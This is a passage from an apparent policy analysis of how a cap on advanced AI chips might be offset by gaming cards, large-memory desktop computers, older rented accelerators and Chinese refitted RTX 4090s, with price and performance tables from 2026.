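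These figures are shares of time. The corresponding shares of arithmetic are smaller, because chips wait on memory during decode and some wait for others to finish. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the generation phase. Time is still the right measure for a laboratory short of accelerators, because a chip that is idle in the middle of a step cannot do other work.

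If generation takes 70 per cent of the time and moves entirely to uncapped hardware, the same capped chips can make up to 3.3 times as many updates, or up to 11 times as many if generation takes 91 per cent. The uncapped hardware has to generate text fast enough to supply those updates. If a card generates text half as fast as a capped chip, replacing 700 capped chips takes 1,400 cards.

Generating answers for reinforcement learning suits weak hardware in some ways. No user is waiting for a reply, so a card can generate many answers at once, even if each is slow. The cards also exchange little data, apart from receiving new weights after each update. For a model with 32 billion 16-bit weights, that means sending 64 gigabytes, which takes 51 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second cable. In the experiments on speculative decoding, generation took 100 to 134 seconds per step, so the transfer would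 be a noticeable delay. It would matter less for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model described in *SortedRL* (2026), where generation takes 15 to 20 minutes per step.

The cards handle long answers less well because the caches fill their small memories, which reduces the number of answers they can generate at once. Faster generation methods could also shrink the share of work that a laboratory can move to them. Speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, cut generation time by 35 to 43 per cent without changing the time for the updates.

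Leading laboratories rarely disclose how much of their training computation goes to reinforcement learning. The earlier stage, in which a model learns from existing text, has no comparable block of inference that gaming cards could take over, but it can use any accelerators those cards free up.

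## Apple and other desktop computers with large shared memory

Gaming cards run small models well but have too little memory for the largest ones. Some desktop computers have much more memory but read it more slowly. The top version of Apple's Mac Studio has 512 gigabytes, more than six H100s combined, but only about a third of one H100's memory bandwidth. It can run a very large model for one person but is a poor choice for serving thousands. In 2026 even private buyers had trouble getting one.

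### One pool of memory

In an ordinary PC, the main processor and the graphics card each have their own memory. A model runs at full speed only if it fits in the card's memory, which is usually the smaller of the two. Unified memory is a single pool that the processor and the graphics cores share, so the graphics cores can use most of the machine's memory. On AMD's latest machine, for example, they can use up to 160 of its 192 gigabytes, according to StorageReview.

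GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, has about 744 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 418 gigabytes, according to Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026). It fits in the memory of one 512GB Mac Studio, which costs $22,299 according to Miller's *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Fitting it on H100s would take six of them, and on B300s two. The two B300s would cost about $80,000 without a server.

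The table compares the three main desktop machines, as sold in late 2026, with a B300.

| | Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) | Nvidia DGX Spark | AMD Ryzen AI Halo | Nvidia B300 (chip only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 512 GB | 128 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 0.27 TB/s | about 0.27 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Price | $22,299 | $6,995 | $7,299 | $40,000 |
| Price per gigabyte | $44 | $55 | $38 | $139 |
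| Bandwidth per $1,000 | 54 GB/s | 39 GB/s | 37 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Power | a few hundred watts | up to 240 W | 120 W (processor) | up to 1,400 W |

The DGX Spark's price comes from Funk (2026), *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, and the AMD machine's from Lilly (2026), *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495*. The new Mac's power draw is the least certain entry. Pinggy puts it at a couple of hundred watts, while YugaTech's *Apple Mac Studio (2025)* lists a maximum of 480 watts for the previous model.

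All three machines use low-power memory of the kind found in phones and laptops. Each gigabyte in the Mac or AMD machine costs less than a third as much as in a chip with HBM, and each gigabyte in the DGX Spark costs about 40 per cent as much. But the B300 provides about four to five times as much bandwidth per dollar. The gap in arithmetic is wider. AMD rates its machine at 61 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 8 trillion per $1,000, compared with 56 trillion per $1,000 for the B300. These machines are therefore a poor first choice for a buyer short of training capacity.

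### Speed for one user

Most published tests of these machines measure one user at a time. The results below come from Hardware Corner, MacStories and AMD.

| Machine | Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Reading the prompt (tokens/s) | Generating the answer (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max, 128 GB | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 8-bit | 4,000 | 754 | 79 |
| Apple M5 Max, 128 GB | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 8-bit | 32,000 | 1,887 | 69 |
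| Apple M5 Max, 128 GB | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 8-bit | 64,000 | 1,432 | 48 |
| Apple M3 Ultra, 512 GB | GLM-5.2 | not given | not given | up to 17 |
| Apple M3 Ultra, 512 GB | Kimi K3 | not given | not given | up to 3 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo, 128 GB | not named | 128,000 | 446 | 36 |

Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) tests a chip with half the M5 Ultra's bandwidth. The test used a sparse model with 80 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active, so bandwidth alone would allow about 200 tokens per second, but the chip reached 79 at best. That is faster than most people read, but a prompt of 64,000 tokens takes about 45 seconds to process before the answer begins. By AMD's figures, a prompt of 128,000 tokens takes nearly five minutes. Prompts of that length are common when a model works through a large body of code.

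The two results for the M3 Ultra, the M5 Ultra's predecessor, come from MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS*. If speed rises in line with bandwidth, the M5 Ultra should run GLM-5.2 at about 25 tokens per second. Kimi K3's official weights don't fit in 512 gigabytes. Someone did get the model to run on a single M3 Ultra, but at 3 tokens per second, so a page of text takes several minutes.

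Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* compared an older Mac chip, the M4 Max, with the processor in Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's previous processor. The Mac had twice the memory bandwidth of either. On gpt-oss-120b, it generated answers 1.5 times as fast as the Nvidia chip and 1.6 times as fast as the AMD chip, but it processed prompts more slowly than the Nvidia chip. In a test with a long prompt, the Nvidia machine used less energy overall than the Mac because it processed the prompt much faster.

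Apple has since reduced this weakness. The M5 chips have matrix-multiplication units in every graphics core, and Apple (2026) reports that the M5 Max processes prompts up to 3.9 times as fast as the M4 Max.

### Several Macs linked together

Udinmwen (2026), in *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*, points out that the two smaller machines cost less than the large one, yet together have the same total memory, twice the bandwidth and twice the graphics cores. However, a large AI model has to be split between them.

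Apple's machines connect through Thunderbolt 5 cables, which carry up to 120 gigabits per second. The software uses remote direct memory access, a way for one computer to read another's memory with very little delay. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling linked M3 Ultra machines with a combined 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough for models such as Kimi K2 Thinking that are too large for any one Mac.

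Linking machines adds memory, but it speeds up a single answer only if the machines work on each layer of the model together. In Apple's own tests, four Mac Studios ran inference up to three times as fast as one. Four machines have four times the bandwidth of one, so they reached at most three quarters of the speed that their combined bandwidth would allow.

A simple model gives an idea of where the gain would stop. If one machine takes one unit of time per token, four machines should take 1/4, but Apple's result implies 1/3. Suppose the difference, 1/12, is a fixed delay for exchanging results:

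2 machines: 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/12) = 1.7 times as fast

8 machines: 1 ÷ (1/8 + 1/12) = 4.8 times as fast

A cluster can never run more than 12 times as fast as one machine, however many machines the owner adds. The real limit is probably much lower, because the delay tends to grow with the number of machines. The M5 Ultra model also has only six Thunderbolt ports, so a cluster can have at most seven machines if each needs a direct cable to every other.

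### Cost per token

A DGX Spark can hold gpt-oss-120b. Generating each token requires reading about 5 gigabytes from memory, so the Spark's bandwidth limits it to at most 55 tokens per second for one user. The table assumes that the Spark reaches this speed, lasts four years and draws 150 watts, with electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The H100 is priced at $2.35 an hour, the contract price in March 2026. The table assumes it runs at the speeds Martin measured on the slightly faster H200, which were 190 tokens per second for one user and a total of 3,968 for 128 users. Each row compares the two chips' costs of producing a million tokens of answers.

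| Use | DGX Spark, bought | H100, rented all year | H100, rented only while working |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, as much text as a Spark generates in an hour a day | $24 | $285 | $3.40 |
| One user, as much text as a Spark generates when busy 80% of the time | $1.40 | $15 | $3.40 |
| Many users at once, each machine busy 80% of the time | about $0.18 | $0.21 | $0.16 |

Buying the Spark makes sense for someone who needs an hour of output a day only if the alternative is an accelerator that sits idle for the other 23 hours. Renting by the hour is far cheaper, even if short rentals cost two or three times the contract price. The Spark best suits one heavy user, such as a programmer whose software agents run day and night.

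The Spark's figure in the last row is much less certain, because it comes from scaling down Martin's result for a workstation card with 64 users in proportion to bandwidth. That gives about 410 tokens per second in total. The Spark and the accelerator cost nearly the same, but each of the Spark's users would get only 6 tokens per second, while each of the accelerator's 128 users gets 31. The Spark's cost also leaves out the building and staff that the accelerator's rental price includes. The H100 is also no longer the strongest accelerator to compare against, since SemiAnalysis puts the B200's cost per token on this model at less than a quarter of the H100's.

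Long prompts make sharing even harder. Processing one prompt already keeps the graphics cores busy, so processing several together saves little time. If ten people each sent an M5 Max a 64,000-token prompt at the same moment, the last would wait more than seven minutes for an answer to begin.

A commercial service recovers the cost of an accelerator by keeping its processors in use with work from many customers. A private owner who doesn't share the machine would leave much of that capacity idle, so they waste less money on a machine with modest computing power. The owner's data also stays on site, which can matter more to a law firm or a clinic than the cost per token.

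AMD advertises a three-year cost up to six times lower than the cloud's, but it compares its machine with the list price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, not with a rented accelerator. Assuming eight hours of work a day and ten prompt tokens for every answer token, the cloud bill is about $28,200, and the AMD machine costs about $4,600 with electricity. The calculation uses the May price of the 128-gigabyte version. Mujtaba (2026) reported in June, in *AMD Tackles NVIDIA's $4679 DGX Spark AI PC*, that this version went on sale at $3,999. At the 192-gigabyte machine's price and the same speed, the cloud would cost about 3.6 times as much as the AMD machine.

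Slow replies matter little when a model is generating text for reinforcement learning. If a cap doubled the H100's rent, the Spark would be clearly cheaper for that work by these estimates. However, buyers would need about ten Sparks to match the output of one H200, and they would have to find that many.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Prices of these machines rose steeply during 2026. The new Mac Studio has a faster chip than the old one, so only part of the increase in its starting price reflects the shortage. Each of the other two rows compares prices for the same amount of memory.

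| | Before the shortage | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest Mac Studio with an Ultra chip | $3,999 | $5,499 |
| Raising a Mac Studio from 96 to 512 GB | $4,000 | $15,500 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 | $6,995 |

In February, Nvidia's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributed the DGX Spark's first price increase, to $4,699, to "memory supply constraints." By October, Nvidia's partners were offering a version with half the memory for $4,999.

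Apple at first withdrew models instead of charging much more for them. MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple stopped selling the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio in March and that buyers of the 256-gigabyte version faced waits into May. By May buyers could order at most 96 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware. The 512-gigabyte option returned in October, with delivery a month or more away.

There is fairly good evidence that AI users contributed to the shortage. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors on 30 April that supply of the Mac mini and Mac Studio might take several months to meet demand. He partly blamed their popularity with people running AI agents, according to Ars Technica's *Apple may take "several months" to catch up to Mac mini* (2026). Cook also said that Apple had underestimated this demand, according to MacRumors' *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini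 RAM Options* (2026). Tom's Hardware links the shortage to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents that became popular in early 2026, and reports that delivery times rose from six days to six weeks.

A chief executive would naturally rather talk about popular products than missing parts, and the memory shortage would have hit the largest configurations even without AI buyers. Fortune (2026) reported that Apple also raised laptop prices in June, including the price of a budget model that few people buy to run large models. AI demand therefore explains why the two desktops ran short together better than it explains why the versions with the most memory became unavailable first.

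Buyers who turned to desktop computers with large shared memory mostly faced longer waits and higher prices. Supply could not grow much because these machines compete with AI accelerators for memory. According to Tom's Hardware, memory manufacturers could otherwise use the same wafers to make HBM, the memory used in accelerators.

A cap on leading AI chips would free wafers used for their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make ordinary memory for desktop computers. One B300 has as much memory as just over two DGX Sparks, which together have about 8 per cent of its bandwidth. HBM takes more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so the wafer area used for one B300's memory could supply more Sparks than that. If HBM takes three times as much area, those Sparks would together have about 23 per cent of the B300's bandwidth. Apple, Nvidia and AMD would also need enough processors to go with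 the memory.

### How a cap would treat them

A cap that counted only data-centre accelerators, or only chips with HBM, would exempt all three machines. It would not exempt every desktop computer, though. Nvidia's DGX Station is a desktop tower built around a data-centre chip with HBM, and one was listed online for nearly $100,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online*). A rule based on HBM would cover that machine whether or not it was in a data centre.

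Most limits on total processing performance would not cover the smaller machines either. AMD's machine has a score of 976, about 6 per cent of an H100's. Nvidia advertises 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the DGX Spark, which gives a score of 4,000. If that figure assumes sparsity, as the advertised speeds of Nvidia's cards do, the score is only 2,000.

MIRI's draft treaty lists matrix-multiplication units as one sign of an AI chip. A rule that covered every chip with these units would include the Mac Studio and many ordinary laptops.

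## Prices and use of older accelerators in the shortage of 2026

An accelerator normally becomes cheaper to rent as faster ones come out, but in 2026 rents for many older chips went up. The six-year-old A100 cost about 20 per cent more to rent in September than in March, and fewer A100s stood idle. Some of the new demand probably came from customers who couldn't get newer chips, though demand was rising for nearly every kind of accelerator. Nobody can make more A100s to meet this demand. Keeping old chips in service for longer would replace only about 1 per cent of the arithmetic speed that a cap removed, and somewhat more of the memory bandwidth.

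### Rents over the year

The table gives rents per chip per hour.

| Date and kind of price | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, one-year contract | $1.70 | | |
| March 2026, one-year contract | $2.35 | | |
| Early August, hourly | $2.69 | | |
| 7 September, hourly | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| Mid-October, hourly | $2.74 | | |
| Late November, market rate | | $6.53 | |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis. The August and September prices come from Ornn's index, as reported in the Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The H100's 22 per cent rise in a month depends on which days are compared, because its price moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within those 30 days.

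The October price comes from a different index, so the apparent fall from $3.28 may not be real. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that index, which is based on actual deals, with a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week. The difference between them is larger than most of the disputed price changes, so comparisons within one index are safer.

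Most of those comparisons show rents rising. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, the company's finance chief said that H100 rents had risen 20 per cent since January and A100 rents nearly 15 per cent. By late November the H100 cost almost 60 per cent more to rent than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026).

Rents generally rose more for the newest chips. The B200's hourly rent was 28 per cent higher in November than in May, according to data from the price tracker Silicon Data in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. This was a clearly larger rise than for the H100 or A100. Prices for two-year B200 contracts rose only 14 per cent, which suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease.

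Advertised prices diverged more widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares median hourly prices for October 2024 and November 2026. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones. It rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group, but that overstates the increase because most of those chips were barely on the market in October 2024. The fall for the oldest group suggests that buyers were not desperate enough to rent whatever chip was available.

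### Fuller use of the A100

Occupancy is the share of listed chips that customers are renting. Ornn found that A100 occupancy at the cloud companies it tracks rose from 74 per cent on 1 March to 90 per cent on 1 September, while the number of A100s listed rose by 13 per cent. Together these imply a large increase in rented capacity:

(0.90 × 1.13) ÷ 0.74 = 1.37, or 37 per cent more

Worldwide use of these chips rose by less than rentals of listed chips did, because the extra listings must have come from other owners or expired contracts, and another customer may have been using those chips before. Higher occupancy alone accounts for a rise of 22 per cent. Going from 90 per cent to full occupancy would add at most another 11 per cent.

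H100s and H200s were also hard to find. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis looked for 64 of them, and half the providers it asked had sold out. AI laboratories were renewing the leases on their old clusters, which kept those chips off the market. Some tenants sublet part of what they had rented.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, announced the best-known long contract. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief said that the company had signed an A100 contract running into 2029 "at an attractive price". Press reports referred to "contracts" in the plural, but the company described only one and did not disclose its size or price. CoreWeave said that its older chips were largely sold out, though only a "very limited part" of its fleet was coming up for renewal. In July it raised prices by about 25 per cent across its products, old and new.

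CoreWeave borrows against its chips, so it has an incentive to say they last a long time, but Ornn's estimates are consistent with its account. They put the hourly rent on a five-year A100 contract at 80 per cent of the one-month rate, compared with 60 per cent for the H100 and 54 per cent for the B200. The A100 design would be more than 11 years old by the end of such a contract. These figures are analysts' estimates and do not commit anyone to rent at those prices.

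### China's grey market

In China, old chips may have risen in price even more than new ones. In June 2026 the Financial Times spoke to Chinese traders who sell restricted Nvidia chips. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) reports their account that black-market prices had more than doubled, and that a server with Nvidia's B300s had cost 4 million yuan six months earlier. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Buyers were also turning to gaming cards, and workshops refit some of these with more memory.

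At the usual eight chips per server, $82,000 is about $10,000 per A100, the price assumed in the comparison of training costs.

This market is closer to one under a cap than the American rental market is, because a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at customs had cut off new supplies. But the United States also restricts A100 exports to China, so the crackdown probably made A100s scarcer as well as sending buyers who couldn't get B300s towards them. The tripling combines both effects. The figures also come from traders who had stock to sell, and an illegal market has no public record of deals to check them against.

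### The fall in November

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published on 30 November, described a sudden surplus of new chips at some sellers. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks, according to a summary of that report in 凤凰网's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). One cause was a new American rule that stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, so the owners of those chips needed other tenants. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres had also reduced demand.

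SemiAnalysis measured a smaller fall of 10 per cent in contract rents for the B300 and GB300 in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts, as reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply and saw no weakening of demand. The American rule alone had freed about 300 megawatts of capacity.

By SemiAnalysis' conversion, 300 megawatts would run about 144,000 GB300s, less than 1 per cent of the 16.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expected makers to ship in 2026. This small amount could have a large effect on prices because five-year contracts had absorbed nearly all new chips, leaving few for anyone who wanted a shorter lease. Rents in such a thin market can swing widely while the total amount of computing hardly changes.

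Older chips became cheaper too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Ornn's index for the H200 had fallen 16 per cent since early November, while the B200 had fallen about 9 per cent. Laboratories had held on to clusters of older chips in March, but Anthropic later decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Their owner, SpaceX, offered them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate.

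Some AI start-ups had rented more computing power than they needed. One was reselling computing time even though its AI business earned tens of millions of dollars a month, according to brokers cited in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026). Part of the earlier shortage may therefore have come from companies reserving chips in case they became harder to get.

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to SemiAnalysis that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast links. He said rents had fallen mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips whose users did not need fast links. Musk rents out both kinds, so he is not a neutral source. If he is right, the part of the market that weaker hardware could serve most easily was the first to have spare chips.

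Musk was also looking for outside capacity to run SpaceX's Grok models, so that the company could keep its Colossus 2 data centre for training. Under a cap, a company could similarly run its models on uncapped hardware and keep its capped chips for training. Musk would accept only GB300s that were already running, but a cap might have forced him to consider other hardware.

### Substitution or higher demand for everything

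The A100's rent and occupancy can rise with or without substitution. If AI agents become popular and every company wants more computing, rents rise for A100s and B200s alike, even though nobody has taken an A100 in place of a B200. If total demand stays the same but a delivery of B200s arrives six months late, and its buyers rent A100s while they wait, that substitution also raises the A100's rent and occupancy.

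In 2026, demand rose generally and new hardware was delayed. SemiAnalysis traces the shortage partly to demand from coding agents and from image and video generation. It also found that higher memory prices had made servers so expensive that some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters, which resembles a delay in delivery. The report on the H100's 60 per cent price rise suggests that tight credit may also have contributed. Companies that cannot borrow to buy new servers may rent old ones even when new ones are available.

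Relative prices offer limited evidence of whether customers treated older chips as substitutes for newer ones. If an A100 could do any job at a fixed fraction of a B200's speed, customers would compare the two by the cost of the work, and their rents would tend to rise by the same percentage. The B200's rent rose faster, which suggests that many customers did not see older chips as equivalent, even allowing for their lower speed. But substitution depends on the job, since the A100 can produce a token more cheaply than the H100 for some kinds of inference.

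November's price falls are a partial test of substitution in the other direction. If customers readily switch between old and new chips, new supply of the latest chips should reduce rents for old ones, and the H200's rent did fall. But Anthropic's 50,000 H200s were coming onto the market at about the same time, and expensive credit was holding back overall demand. A better test would compare the chip each customer first asked for with the one they finally rented. Ornn, which has better data than most, says it has not established why A100 occupancy rose.

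Unlike under a cap, supply also kept growing during the shortage. JPMorgan estimated that chip shipments would rise 61 per cent in 2026, from 10.1 million in 2025, and reach 23.3 million in 2027. Customers who expect a shortage to ease within a year or two may wait, or pay extra for a short lease. If they expected a cap to last, they would have more reason to adapt their software to old chips, and owners would have more reason to repair those chips.

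### How much capacity later retirement could add

Owners usually retire an accelerator while it still covers its running costs, because a newer chip would earn more from the same space and electricity. Under the assumptions in the comparison of training costs, housing and powering an A100 costs about $0.20 an hour, far less than even the oldest chips in Sarı's index rent for. A cap would prevent many of those replacements, so the old chips would stay in use.

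Few operators publish how many accelerators they retire or lose to faults, so estimates of these losses have to start from stated service lives. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that large cloud companies assume five or six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry thinks that is too long and accuses them of understating their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In 2024, an unnamed Google chip architect put the service life at one to three years, though many A100s are still running after six.

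Without a cap, the capacity sold each year might grow about 2.5-fold. That combines JPMorgan's growth in the number of chips with the 1.6-fold yearly growth in speed per chip that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Suppose that a cap holds sales at the level of the last year before it, which counts as 1 unit, and that owners who would have retired chips after five years now keep them all:

removed by the cap in its first year: 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 units

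chips that would have retired that year: 1 ÷ 2.5⁴ = 0.026 units

leakage rate: 0.026 ÷ 1.5 = 1.7 per cent

The table repeats this calculation for other service lives and for memory bandwidth. Bandwidth increases more slowly from one chip to the next, so yearly sales measured in bandwidth grow only about 1.9-fold.

| Normal service life | Speed, after 1 year | Speed, after 3 years | Bandwidth, after 1 year | Bandwidth, after 3 years |
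|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.7% | 7.3% | 31% | 19% |
| 5 years | 1.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 6 years | 0.7% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

The percentages are small because the world bought far less capacity five or six years ago than it does now. They are larger for bandwidth, so old chips would do more to preserve inference than training.

The figures in the first row are probably far too high. If chips wear out within three years, their owners cannot keep them longer, however high the rent. Failures would also lower the figures in the other rows. If 5 per cent of chips failed permanently each year, only 77 per cent would still work after five years.

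The estimate also assumes that, without a cap, owners would retire their chips on schedule. The A100 contract into 2029 suggests that some already keep them much longer. If owners normally kept chips for nine years without a cap, the leakage rate for speed in the first year would fall below 0.1 per cent, because the cap could then delay retirement only for chips about nine years old, and the world made very few chips that long ago.

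## Gaming cards refitted for AI in China

Workshops in China solder the processors of gaming cards onto new boards that have twice the memory and a cooler suited to servers. Their best-known product is an RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24, which resellers offered for about $3,800 in late 2026. Independent teardowns confirm that the cards exist and work. Each one uses up an ordinary RTX 4090, so the trade moves computing power from gamers to AI users without adding to the world's total. Nobody has a reliable count of these cards, but even a generous guess of 300,000 a year would equal only about 50,000 H100s in rated speed.

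### How the conversion works

The first refits changed the cards' size and cooling but not their amount of memory. A gaming RTX 4090 can take up four slots in a computer. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes photographs from late 2023 of a Chinese factory with pallets of these cards. Workers moved the processors and memory chips to boards two slots wide, with a "blower" fan that suits crowded servers, so that four or more cards would fit in one machine. The factory had reportedly received its cards before the United States banned their export to China.

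Later refits also doubled the memory. An ordinary RTX 4090 has 12 memory chips of 2 gigabytes each, all on one side of the board, and the replacement board has room for 12 more on the other side. Tom's Hardware reports how VIK-on, a Russian technician, did the conversion:

1. Remove the processor and the 12 memory chips from an RTX 4090.
2. Solder them onto the new board, along with 12 more chips (VIK-on took these from broken cards).
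3. Attach the blower cooler that comes with the board.
4. Install leaked and modified Nvidia firmware, the built-in software that starts the card, so that the card accepts the extra memory.

Refitting a card takes skill and good soldering equipment, but not much time. Gamers Nexus, an American hardware channel, filmed a Hong Kong shop refitting one in two hours, according to a reader's comment on 3DTested.

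### More memory at the same speed

The extra memory chips don't change the processor's arithmetic speed. They also don't let it read data faster, because each one shares a connection with a chip on the front. A software readout in TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* shows the same memory bandwidth as before, just over 1 terabyte per second. A dense model that filled all 48 gigabytes could therefore produce at most 21 tokens per second for one user.

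Refitting the cards lets a server hold larger models. Qwen 3.5 397B needs about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Eight ordinary RTX 4090s have 192 gigabytes in total, slightly too little, while eight refitted cards have 384, which leaves plenty of room for users' caches. The extra memory also helps with small models. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights leaves 16 gigabytes free on an ordinary card and 40 on a refitted one, enough for the caches of 2.5 times as many users.

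### Teardowns, tests and listings

The evidence for the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 is good. Uniko's Hardware (2025) compared the boards in several Chinese teardown videos and found two main designs, both with 12 memory chips on each side. The power circuits differed between versions, which suggests the makers kept developing them. Early cards needed a special driver (the software a computer uses to control the card).

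Nvidia's ordinary drivers worked with the 48GB RTX 4090 by the time a Russian YouTube channel took one apart. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* reports that the card ran at a steady 2.7 gigahertz through a half-hour graphics test, with the processor at 70°C and the memory at 86°C. The fan reached 65 decibels, which the reviewer compared to an aeroplane. Zuhair, writing for the hardware site Wccftech, concluded from the channel's tests that the card was suitable only for AI work.

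A half-hour test is short for hardware that might have to run for years. Reviews on the website of C2 Computer, a Hong Kong reseller, are mostly from satisfied buyers who mention the noise, but a seller's own website is a poor source of information about failures.

Marketplace listings are much weaker evidence than teardowns. C2 Computer's *(NEW PARALLEL) NVIDIA RTX 4090 48GB 384BIT GDDR6X Graphics Card* lists the width of the memory connection as 384 bits in the title but 512 in the specifications. Such pages show asking prices, but not how many cards are sold.

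### Costs and prices

The board and cooler cost about $142 in China, according to Tom's Hardware, and memory chips cost $24 each. The conversion therefore cost $430 in parts:

$142 + 12 × $24 = $430

The donor card costs far more, and whether the conversion is profitable depends largely on its price. Tom's Hardware assumed the launch price of $1,599, for a total of $2,029. PC Gamer's *Upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of VRAM is (slightly) easier* uses the 180,000 roubles VIK-on paid, for a total of $2,583. Finished cards typically sold for about $3,320 at the time, so the refitter's margin before labour and shipping was roughly $1,290 using Tom's Hardware's total and $740 using PC Gamer's.

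By 2026, refitting new RTX 4090s was no longer profitable. In May, TweakTown's price tracker showed a new one for $3,840 in the United States, about as much as C2 Computer was asking for a finished 48-gigabyte card. Refitters therefore need used cards, old stock or salvaged processors to make a profit.

The table shows prices for 48-gigabyte cards. The RTX 4090D is a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 that Nvidia made for China. The first price comes from TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*, the March 2026 price from C2 Computer's *(NEU PARALLEL) NVIDIA RTX 4090D 48 GB*, and the last from Viperatech's *Peladn Geforce Rtx 4090 48GB Turbo*.

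| Date | Card | Price | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | RTX 4090D | $2,500 | Press report |
| March 2025 | RTX 4090, water-cooled | 25,999 yuan (about $3,600) | Listing |
| April 2025 | RTX 4090D | $2,735 to $5,470 | Press report |
| 2025 | RTX 4090 | $3,320 | Press report |
| March 2026 | RTX 4090D | HK$24,500 (about $3,100) | Listing |
| Mid-2026 | RTX 4090 | HK$29,800 (about $3,800) | Listing |
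| December 2026 | RTX 4090 | $3,800 | Listing |

Prices for the refitted cards rose only modestly while the RTX 5090's price more than tripled from its launch level. At $3,800, a refitted card costs $79 per gigabyte of memory, compared with $139 for a B300 and $206 for an RTX 5090 at $6,600. The refitted card also has more rated speed per dollar than the RTX 5090. Sellers presumably don't charge more because buyers want a discount for a card without a warranty.

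Nvidia's official counterpart to the refitted RTX 4090 is the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card of the same generation with 48 gigabytes of memory. TweakTown put its price at $7,000, which is $5,400 more than the RTX 4090's launch price, although doubling the 4090's memory costs a workshop $430 in parts. Refitters profit from this gap, and a cap that raised the prices of official AI hardware would probably widen it.

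The official card draws about 300 watts, according to Uniko's Hardware, compared with 450 for the refitted one. At the hosting and electricity prices assumed for the training comparison, the extra 150 watts cost about $2,100 over four years, or about two-thirds of the $3,200 saved by buying the refitted card. Owners can avoid much of that cost by limiting the card's power. One of C2 Computer's reviewers set an RTX 4090D to 350 watts and noticed very little loss of performance.

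### Other cards and factory lines

Workshops have refitted other gaming cards in the same way. TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM* reported that RTX 4080s with doubled memory were on sale on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, for just over 10,000 yuan (about $1,480). RTX 2080 Tis with 22 gigabytes of memory were selling for around $500 on eBay. The article said the RTX 4080 conversions appeared to be a regular part of the second-hand market by then, rather than one-off repair jobs.

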